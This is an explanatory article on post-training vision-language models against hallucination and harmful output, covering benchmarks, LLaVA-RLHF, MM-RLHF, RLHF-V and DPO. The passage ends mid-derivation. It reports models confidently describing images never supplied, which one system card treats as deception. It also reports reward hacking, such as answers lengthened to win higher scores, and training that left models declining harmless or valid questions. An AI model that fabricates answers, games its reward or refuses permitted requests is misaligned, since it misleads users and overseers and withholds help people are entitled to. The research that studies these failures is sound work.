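# Post-training alignment against hallucination and harmful outputs in vision-language models

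## How vision-language models go wrong and how the errors are measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and invoices, answer questions about medical scans and operate software from screenshots. Research papers also call them multimodal large language models or large vision-language models. Two recurring faults are describing things that are not in the image and helping with harmful requests that a text-only model would refuse. Developers try to reduce both through post-training, which is training done after pretraining to change how a model behaves, and by changing how the finished model generates its answers.

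### How a model produces an answer

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model on which researchers have tried many remedies for hallucination, the image takes up 576 positions in that sequence.

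*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes other designs. Some models use a set of learned queries to pick out visual information. Others, such as Fuyu-8B, have no separate encoder and pass raw patches through a single linear layer.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image $v$, the question $q$ and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps:

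$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

A decoding rule uses the probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The image is one of three inputs, and nothing in the formula requires the probabilities to depend on it.

Training usually has two stages. Developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector, using images and captions from the web. The second stage, instruction tuning, uses examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a response. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. In both stages, the loss usually depends only on how probable the model makes the example text, not on whether that probability came from the image or the surrounding words.

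### Hallucination and harmful output

A vision-language model hallucinates when its answer includes content that the image does not support. Bai and colleagues sort hallucinations into errors about objects (naming a fence where there is none), attributes (describing pink blossom on a tree of another colour) and relations (describing people as "standing around her, watching" when they are doing something else). They count a wrong number of objects as an attribute error and a wrong position as a relation error. Object hallucination has received most of the attention, partly because a program can check an answer against a list of the objects in the image.

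Bai and colleagues also count leaving out objects as a failure, but note that the field has not made it a priority because human judges care more about correctness than detail and rarely notice what a caption omits. This is a reasonable account of what people prefer, but a risky basis for measurement, because the easiest way for a model to stop hallucinating is to leave things out.

A harmful output is an answer that helps with, or expresses, something the model should refuse or handle safely, such as instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at the person in a photograph. With image input, a user can put the dangerous part of a request in the picture and keep the text innocuous ("how do I make this?"). The underlying language model, however, may have learned to refuse only from text examples.

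Researchers treat hallucination and harmful outputs as alignment problems because they come at least partly from a gap between what training optimises and what people want, and not only from weak visual perception. Training a model to reproduce example answers only approximates training it to be accurate and safe, and the approximation fails where the examples are wrong or never show a refusal. In its system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI goes further and classifies confident answers about a missing image as deception. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour when a fallible grader gives a confident attempt a high score.

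### Why models hallucinate

The explanation with the most theory behind it is the language prior: what the model would expect to say from text alone, whatever the image shows. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their training losses is

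$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain the answer $A$ is and $I$ is the information that the image $V$ adds once the question $Q$ is known. Take the question "What colour is the banana?" The answer is nearly always yellow, so the image adds almost nothing and the loss barely separates a model that looks from one that doesn't. The result concerns ideal models with unlimited data. It shows that training permits a model to ignore the image, not that any particular model does.

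Ahmed and colleagues tested how often five hosted models could answer questions about images without seeing them, using ten question sets that ranged from chest X-rays to scanned documents. For 46% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by from about 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another.

Objects that often occur together cause a narrower version of the same problem. Pictures of laid tables usually contain forks, so "fork" is a probable next word after "a table with plates and", even when the photograph shows chopsticks. The table, which is in the image, triggers the error by leading the model to add an object that usually appears with it.

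Flawed instruction data is a third cause. Bai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training conversations about images from text alone, so some of the "correct" answers describe things that nobody checked against the picture. The data also contains few examples that ask about something absent or show a model declining to answer, and models trained on it tend to answer yes.

Accurate training data can still do harm if it contains no examples of a model declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on ordinary questions paired with the right images. When the researchers substituted a blank or wrong image, the model answered as though the image supported the question in 44.7% of cases before this training and 96.4% afterwards. Its accuracy on the right images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. Adding blank images to the training data,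 with a refusal as the target answer, eliminated the error on blank images but left the rate on wrong images at 91.6%. The effect is large, but this evidence comes from one model and one training recipe.

The last explanation applies to long answers. Each token the model writes is added to the input for the next, so the model's own text makes up a growing share of the input while the image portion stays the same size. An early mistake remains in that input and can lead to others, as when a wrongly mentioned dog makes a leash more likely. Detailed descriptions also tend to begin with the conspicuous objects and leave the small, doubtful ones for the end. These causes overlap in practice, and a non-existent fork in the last line of a long caption could come from any of them.

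### Images that were never supplied

Stronger models still rely on the language prior. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University, tested frontier models on visual questions without supplying the images. Its benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions that need a picture ("What is the license plate number shown?"), ten in each of 20 categories from dermatology to astronomy. The researchers gave the models no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

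GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

Adding a stock instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models flagged the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the programming interface, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one removed this difference. The researchers used the same line in a medical test, where they asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of absent image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals,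 and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. Because those prompts falsely stated that a file was attached, the test resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting to attach the picture.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the whole input, not just a detail. Judged against the image, though, a mirage is the extreme case of hallucination, in which the output comes entirely from the language prior.

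They also measured how well models do on standard tests using the prior alone. Four frontier models took six visual benchmarks without the images and kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio doesn't correct for guessing, which would get about half the answers right on one of the benchmarks, a set of yes-or-no questions. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions that the researchers ran with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 correctly without images (48%) and 76% with them. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the model still keeps a little under half of its margin over chance without images, which is a lot for a test of vision.

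GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model which proceeds as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the questions, though they did not examine the mechanism directly. They showed that such patterns exist by fine-tuning a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat the frontier models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

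Asadi and colleagues note that these results do not show that models ignore images they do receive. An answer alone cannot show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the response to an image and question, $M(x, q)$, with the response to the question alone, $M(\varnothing, q)$, and treats the resulting label as a proxy for whether the model used the image.

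OpenAI's tests show that training can make this behaviour more or less common. The company removes the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and counts how often a model answers anyway. o3 answered 87% of the time. For GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI removed important inputs from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. The rate fell to 9%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports higher rates for later models, about 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Part of the rise came from prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention a missing chart. With looser formats, the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking fell to 54%, still well above that of GPT-5.1 Thinking.

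Later studies supply an image that is useless for answering the question. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired each question with its own image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a black rectangle. They tested 14 models, first with a standard prompt and then with one that asked the model to classify the image as well as answer. Their published rates are percentages of all inputs, so the maximum is 75%, because only three of the four image types are unusable. The table converts these rates to percentages of the unusable inputs.

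| Model | Answered anyway, standard prompt | Accepted as relevant, classifying prompt | Classification accuracy over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 88% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% | 35% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 100% | 12% | 48% |

The first three models could spot most of the bad images when the prompt asked them to, but mostly didn't by default. That difference is much of the reason for calling this an alignment problem. Llama-3.2 failed either way. Phi-3.5 has the lowest error rate in the second column, but that rate is misleading because the model labelled nearly every input as unrelated.

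The first column probably overstates the problem. The judge checked only whether the response expressed uncertainty, so a model that correctly described the wrong image still counted as failing. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge a caption of the image the model had received, and found failure rates between 45% and 88% for unmodified open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 45% of the time in their test, against 98% in the earlier one. Instructing it to answer directly doubled its failure rate to 90%. Size helps somewhat, as the rate within the Qwen2.5-VL family fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

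### Measures of hallucination

The oldest measure in common use is CHAIR, which checks captions against the objects that human annotators marked in a photograph. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR has two forms, one calculated per object mention and the other per caption. A caption with one error among twenty mentions scores 5% on the first and counts as a complete failure on the second, so the per-caption form is especially sensitive to length. CHAIR normally covers the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It does not count invented objects outside those categories, or wrong colours.

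Both forms ignore what the caption leaves out. Coverage accounts for these omissions by measuring the share of objects in the image that the caption names. If an image holds 10 objects and a caption mentions 8 distinct objects, 2 of them wrong, coverage is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

| Caption | Correct mentions | Wrong mentions | Hallucinated mentions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 25% | 60% |
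| Cut to its first 4 correct mentions | 4 | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Same length, errors replaced by real objects | 8 | 0 | 0% | 80% |

CHAIR gives the last two captions the same perfect score, but they differ in coverage. One could come from a model that makes better use of the image, while a model could produce the other just by stopping early.

AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with fuller annotations, reports coverage (called Cover), its own CHAIR score, and the share of answers that contain any hallucination. It also includes yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. Object HalBench applies the CHAIR idea to detailed descriptions, using a language model to pick out the objects mentioned, and reports hallucination rates per response and per object mention. It doesn't measure coverage, so a lower rate on Object HalBench alone could come from either kind of caption described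 above.

POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, rather than with captions. Half the questions are about absent objects. These are chosen at random in the easiest setting, from objects common across the dataset in the next, and from objects that usually appear with those in the image in the hardest. Researchers report accuracy and the yes ratio, the share of questions the model answers with yes, which should be near 50%. A model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy and a respectable-looking F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 67%.

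A change in a model's yes ratio can raise its accuracy even if its vision has not improved. Suppose a model answers yes to 95 of 100 questions about present objects and to 45 of 100 about absent ones. Its accuracy is 75% and its yes ratio is 70%. If the model becomes more reluctant to say yes, it might answer yes to only 81 of the questions about present objects and 19 of those about absent ones. Its accuracy rises to 81%, but under the standard model of noisy judgements, its ability to tell present objects from absent ones has hardly changed.

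MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions on topics such as attributes, counts and spatial relations. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human reference and grades it from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. An uninformative answer with no false claims gets a 3, so vague answers don't raise the hallucination rate, though they lower the average grade. With only 96 questions, the sampling error for a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way, which is larger than many differences one would like to interpret.

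### Measures of harmful output

The basic measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. OpenAI instead publishes the share of safe responses. For disallowed requests that combine text and images, it reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking responded safely in 94.1% of self-harm cases and 100% of attack-planning cases. The other categories fall between these figures or also reach 100%. OpenAI staff reviewed the self-harm failures and found that the automatic grader had marked some acceptable answers as unsafe. When error rates are this low, the grader's mistakes can affect the measured rate as much as the model's.

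A model that refuses everything has an unsafe response rate of zero, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, just as caption evaluations need to measure coverage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. For requests with images, the card reports only safety, so readers cannot tell whether any safety gains there came with more refusals of harmless requests.

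### Two routes to improvement

One group of methods changes the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Other methods in this group use preference pairs, which are two answers to the same input with one marked as better. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, then trains the original model to score highly with it. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on the pairs directly. A second group of methods leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes when the model answers. Contrastive decoding, for instance, takes the scores the model gives to words with the real input and subtracts the scores it gives them with a degraded input. A simpler method is a gate, which checks whether the image suits the question and withholds the answer if it doesn't.

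Ahmed and colleagues trained 15 models in two stages to handle blank and wrong images. The first stage teaches the projector to match questions with the right images. The second shows the model each question with its own image and with three unusable ones, for which the target answer is to decline. The rate of unsupported answers fell in all 15 models, from 45–88% to 3–18%. When they instead trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unanswerable questions about valid images, the rate stayed at 77%, so the model has to learn to decline because the image is unusable.

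Training that reduced unsupported answers also made models wrongly decline to answer about valid images. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random seed, the rate of wrongly declining ranged from 3.5% to 25%, and the runs with the fewest unsupported answers declined most. One run of InternVL3-8B reduced unsupported answers to 2.9% but declined to answer about 44% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

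A gate that withholds answers worked surprisingly well without any training of the model. It used SigLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image matches a text. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gate and one of the trained versions both had 6% unsupported answers, and the gate wrongly withheld 26% of answers, compared with 29% for the trained version. On valid images, the unmodified model was right 55% of the time, the trained version 45% and the gated model 38%. The gate can only withhold answers, whereas training also changes the answers that remain. On most of the other models, the trained version had fewer unsupported answers than the gate when the two declined equally often on valid images. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge the image before answering cut unsupported answers to 0.8%, the lowest figure, but the model then declined 71% of the questions it should have answered.

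## LLaVA-RLHF: reinforcement learning from human comparisons

By 2023, RLHF was a standard way to train text chatbots. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) adapted it to a vision-language model, to their knowledge the first successful attempt to do so. They named the model LLaVA-RLHF and trained versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their main aim was to reduce hallucination, so they asked people which of two answers contained fewer hallucinations and trained the model to produce the kind of answer people chose.

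### From example answers to human comparisons

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on better data. Sun and colleagues kept 98,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written conversations and added about 122,000 yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions, all based on human annotations. This stage alone raised the 7B model's accuracy on POPE, averaged over the three settings, from 69% to 83% and lowered its yes ratio from 77% to 47%.

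The fine-tuned model then wrote alternative answers for 10,000 held-out conversations, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. Workers first chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and considered helpfulness only if the two tied. This order keeps a detailed but false answer from winning by seeming more useful. The labels were probably noisy, though. In one of the worked examples given to the crowdworkers, about a cat on a couch, the first answer is labeled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation, the first answer hallucinates and the second is factual.

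The third stage trains a reward model on these comparisons. It has the same architecture as LLaVA, except that it outputs one number, the score, instead of text. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(v,q,y^{+}) - r_\theta(v,q,y^{-})\big)\big]$$

Here $r_\theta(v,q,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ to question $q$ about image $v$. The worker preferred $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that $y^{+}$ is the better answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same question, so a score has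 no fixed meaning on its own.

In the last stage, the fine-tuned model learns to write answers that score highly. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(v,q)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\, r_\theta(v,q,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid v,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot\mid v,q)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of about 72,000 images with questions, $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, and $y$ is an answer that it samples. $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is zero when they agree and grows as the trained model moves away from the frozen copy. The coefficient $\beta$, here 0.1, sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Without the penalty, the model could move towards odd text that happens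 to score well but is unlike the answers humans judged to train the reward model.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that maximises the reward. The model samples a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. At each token, another network, the value model, predicts the final score. PPO makes tokens more probable if the answer scores higher than predicted and less probable if it scores lower. It also limits how far one batch can move those probabilities, since the scored answers came from the model before the update. Sun and colleagues ran about 500 steps of 512 answers each, and used a 13B reward model for both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF.

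### Why the reward model failed, and the remedy

Early runs led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving answers that people would judge better. This happened because the reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned model and so shared its visual weaknesses. If both mistake a shadow for a dog, the reward model has no basis for penalizing an answer that mentions the dog. It can still learn to give high scores to full, confident answers, because people like them. In the experiments with plain RLHF, the model learned to write longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

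Sun and colleagues' fix, Factually Augmented RLHF (Fact-RLHF), gave the reward model text that people had already written about the images. Another fix is to keep collecting new comparisons as the model changes, but that is expensive and may not improve the reward model's vision. In Fact-RLHF, the reward model received five human captions for each photograph from COCO and three written explanations of the answer for each question from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset. It had this text both when learning from the comparisons and when scoring new answers, but the model whose answers it scored never received it.

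The captions let the reward model check some claims against text, such as comparing "a dog lies by the door" with five descriptions of the room. They help less with details, because captions usually cover only the main contents of a photograph and may not contradict an invented button on a coat. The method also needs training images that people have already described.

Fixed rules supplemented the learned score. On questions with known answers, a correct choice earned 2 points and a wrong one earned nothing, while an incomplete answer lost 8. The rules also added a length term, calculated by dividing the number of tokens by the maximum of 896 and multiplying the result by −40 for detailed descriptions, −10 for general questions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. A 200-token description therefore lost 8.9 points and a 100-token one lost 4.5, regardless of content. This rule could reduce hallucination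 by shortening descriptions, even if the model made no better use of the image.

### What the training changed

The main tests were MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions, and LLaVA-Bench. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates each answer against one from text-only GPT-4, whose score is set to 100.

| Model | MMHal-Bench grade | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 1.55 | 76% | 81.0 |
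| Fine-tuned 7B | 1.76 | 67% | 86.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 68% | 94.1 |
| LLaVA 13B | 1.11 | 84% | 84.9 |
| Fine-tuned 13B | 2.43 | 55% | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 57% | 95.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the hallucination rate, but reinforcement learning did not lower it further. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model hallucinated in one more answer and the 13B model in two more, which is well within the noise. LLaVA-RLHF's answers still became more useful as measured by the average grade, which also rewards informativeness, even in answers that hallucinate.

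The paper's abstract reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench over other baselines, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. LLaVA-RLHF 13B scored 18% above InstructBLIP-13B, the best model from another team in the full results, and 4% above its own fine-tuned version. The original LLaVA 13B is an especially weak comparison because Sun and colleagues designed the questions to make it hallucinate.

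The gains on LLaVA-Bench are larger, at 8 to 10 points over the fine-tuned models. Complex reasoning improved most at both sizes. For the 7B model, it rose by 14.5 points, while conversation and detailed description each rose by about 4. Complex reasoning was also the only question type for which the rules rewarded longer answers. Sun and colleagues note that automated graders may favour verbose answers, so some of this gain could come from length.

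On POPE, reinforcement learning lowered the 7B model's yes ratio from 47% to 42%, further below the ideal of 50%, while its average accuracy stayed at about 83%. The model answered "no" more often but got no better at telling present objects from absent ones. None of these benchmarks measures coverage, though the paper introducing RLHF-V, a later method, retested LLaVA-RLHF on long image descriptions.

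An ablation with the 7B model gives some idea of what Fact-RLHF's additions contributed. Plain RLHF with a 7B reward model scored 87.8 on LLaVA-Bench, and a 13B reward model raised that to 93.4. Neither improved on the fine-tuned model's 1.8 on MMHal-Bench. Fact-RLHF scored 94.1 and 2.1. The larger reward model accounts for most of the gain in general quality, and Fact-RLHF's additions account for the gain on the hallucination benchmark. But the ablation didn't test those additions individually, so it can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the rules about length and correct answers.

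Sun and colleagues also tried filtering LLaVA's training data with the reward model. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the data according to the model's scores and fine-tuned on the rest. The LLaVA-Bench score rose by less than a point, and the other benchmark scores hardly changed. They suggest this is because filtering never shows the model its own mistakes, and because the reward model may not have been good enough.

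### Reward hacking under controlled conditions

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists guessing from language while ignoring the image as a primary form of reward hacking in vision-language models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced reward hacking to see what reduces or worsens it. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The rewards came from automatic rules rather than human preferences, and a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each answer exploited them.

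| Reward | Hacked answers, 2B model | Hacked answers, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Format, with a strong bonus for refusing | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Also matches keywords in a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Also matches keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 14.1% |

The first reward was deliberately made easy to exploit, and models trained on it refused harmless questions. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as 54.9% of the 32B model's answers were worse than those of the supervised model it started from. In several settings, reward hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, which suggests that training introduced new failures.

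Giving the reward a reference answer helped at every size, which supports the idea behind Fact-RLHF. The keyword check for visual evidence hurt at every size, though only by 2 to 3 points, because a model can name plausible objects without using the image. On questions about charts, where another vision-language model checked the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual rewards help only when the checker is reliable, which is plausible, but their comparison changes the task as well as the checker.

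### MM-RLHF: more comparisons and written critiques

LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, collected 120,000 over two months from more than 50 annotators, and eight experts checked the work. The answers came from strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators scored them for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked them and explained the ranking. If every answer was poor, they wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they put a deliberate error into one. Questions that called for long answers took annotators more than eight minutes each on average.

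The annotators' explanations made it possible to train a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it, using both the answer and the critique to produce the score. The training loss is the sum of a loss for reproducing the critique and the same pairwise loss as in LLaVA-RLHF. Because the explanations were brief, GPT-4o expanded them before training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on 170 pairs from their own dataset. A version that only gave scores chose the better answer 75% of the time. Learning from the annotators' short explanations raised this to 79%, and learning from the expanded explanations raised it to 85%. Accuracy reached 93% when the model was given a human critique of each answer it scored. As with the captions in Fact-RLHF, the reward model was most accurate when people supplied some of the information about the image.

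They then used the human comparisons to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model in the LLaVA family. Instead of PPO they used a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose answers the reward model scores further apart. The MMHal-Bench grade rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the hallucination rate stayed at 38.54% (37 of 96 answers). LLaVA-RLHF had shown the same pattern. On Object HalBench, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell only from 8.5% to 7.7%. The average rate of unsafe behaviour on their safety benchmark fell much further, from 40.2% to 13.9%, though the benchmark does not measure over-refusal.

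Replacing the annotators with reward models produced far smaller gains than human comparisons did. Zhang and colleagues had the 7B model sample eight answers to each question, ranked them with reward models and trained on the resulting pairs. On hard questions all eight answers were sometimes wrong, so even a perfect reward model could not have ranked a correct answer first.

### How well reward models spot hallucinations

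VL-RewardBench is a shared test made up of 1,247 answer pairs. One part measures how often a model picks the answer with fewer hallucinations, and guessing scores 50%. The table combines results from MM-RLHF and two later papers, *Learning What Matters* (2026) and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

| Reward model or judge | Accuracy on hallucination pairs |
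|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward 7B | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 67.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 72.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 2B | 76.2% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward 7B | 79.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 32B | 81.0% |

The MM-RLHF reward model does no better than guessing here, although it scores 85% on pairs from its own dataset. Even the best model in the table, at 81%, gets about one pair in five wrong. That may be good enough for sorting data, but reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

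Much of the work in 2026 tries to get better judgements from fewer human labels. *MSRL* (2026) does much of a reward model's reinforcement learning on text alone, so the model needs fewer comparisons that involve images. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write its grading criteria first, and rewards it when a second model can use those criteria to pick the better answer. The trained model scored 75.2% overall on VL-RewardBench, compared with 72.2% without the extra reward.

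Li and colleagues used no human preferences for training. They took captions from the web and changed a detail in most of them, for instance turning a red fence into a blue one. They then trained a few thousand parameters, attached to a middle layer of a frozen Qwen3-VL model, to score the original caption above the altered one. They used human labels only to choose the layer.

The next experiment by Li and colleagues casts doubt on VL-RewardBench. Qwen3-VL models wrote 16 captions for each image, and a reward model picked one. The reward models trained on altered captions scored well on VL-RewardBench, but their picks contained about as many hallucinations as a caption from greedy decoding. Li and colleagues then trained another reward model on the models' own outputs, which automatic checks had labeled good or bad. Its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2%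 of the two it was compared with, yet it cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points. They used CHAIR both to label the training captions and to measure the result, so this gain covers only the objects that CHAIR counts. It could partly reflect a preference for captions that name fewer objects.

Li and colleagues also used reward models to choose preference pairs for one round of DPO. When a reward model trained on altered captions chose the pairs, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. With random pairs it fell to 41.2%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the reward model.

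## RLHF-V: direct preference optimization on human corrections

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the wrong parts of an answer, and trained the model directly on the corrections. LLaVA-RLHF had trained a reward model on comparisons that recorded only which of two whole answers was better, not why. Despite its name, RLHF-V uses no reinforcement learning and no separate reward model. The base model was Muffin, which has a 13-billion-parameter language model.

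### Why ranking two long answers is a poor signal

Suppose one description of a kitchen miscounts the cups and another puts the sink on the wrong side. Annotators often disagree about which is better, and whichever they choose, the label doesn't show where either mistake is. Yu and colleagues split the difference $Y$ between a preferred and an inferior answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

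$Y_p$ is the true preference, meaning the qualities people care about, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to accompany the preferred answers, such as certain words. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways of phrasing the same thing. Learning the shallow bias can lead to reward hacking. The noise hides the useful signal, so training needs more data, but it doesn't push the model in a wrong direction. Nobody measures these three terms, and the equation is used to reason about which pairs to collect.

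Evidence from text-only models supports this reasoning. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, scored preference pairs by taking the difference in quality between the two answers, as judged by a reward model, and dividing it by how much the answers differed in wording and probability. Datasets with higher scores tended to produce better models (correlation 0.59). In one of the weaker datasets, the preferred answers always came from one model and the rejected answers from another. The preferred answers happened to contain more emojis, and so did the trained model's output.

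A ranking also doesn't identify the right answer. If both answers misread a clock, the model can't learn the correct time from a preference for one of them.

### Correcting only the wrong segments

Yu and colleagues used the model Muffin to answer about 1,400 prompts, some taken from an existing instruction dataset and others written by GPT-4 to request image descriptions. Annotators then rewrote only the segments that the image contradicted. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and miscellaneous errors for 6.8%.

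Each correction yields a preference pair, with the corrected answer preferred and the original rejected. The two answers share their style and most of their words, so little shallow bias or noise remains. But if annotators often fix invented objects by deleting them, the preferred answers will be biased toward naming fewer objects, and the model can learn that bias.

Corrections also improve the preferred answer, which may matter more than its contrast with the rejected one. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the quality of the preferred answers limits how well DPO can work and often matters more than the quality of the rejected ones.

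### From a reward to a loss: how DPO works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO for text models. The derivation starts from the same objective as LLaVA-RLHF: a high reward $r$, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $x$ standing for the image and question together, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

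The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers from $\pi$, so both terms are averages over the same answers. Combining them and dividing by $-\beta$ gives an equivalent minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a distribution $\pi^{*}$ that takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers:

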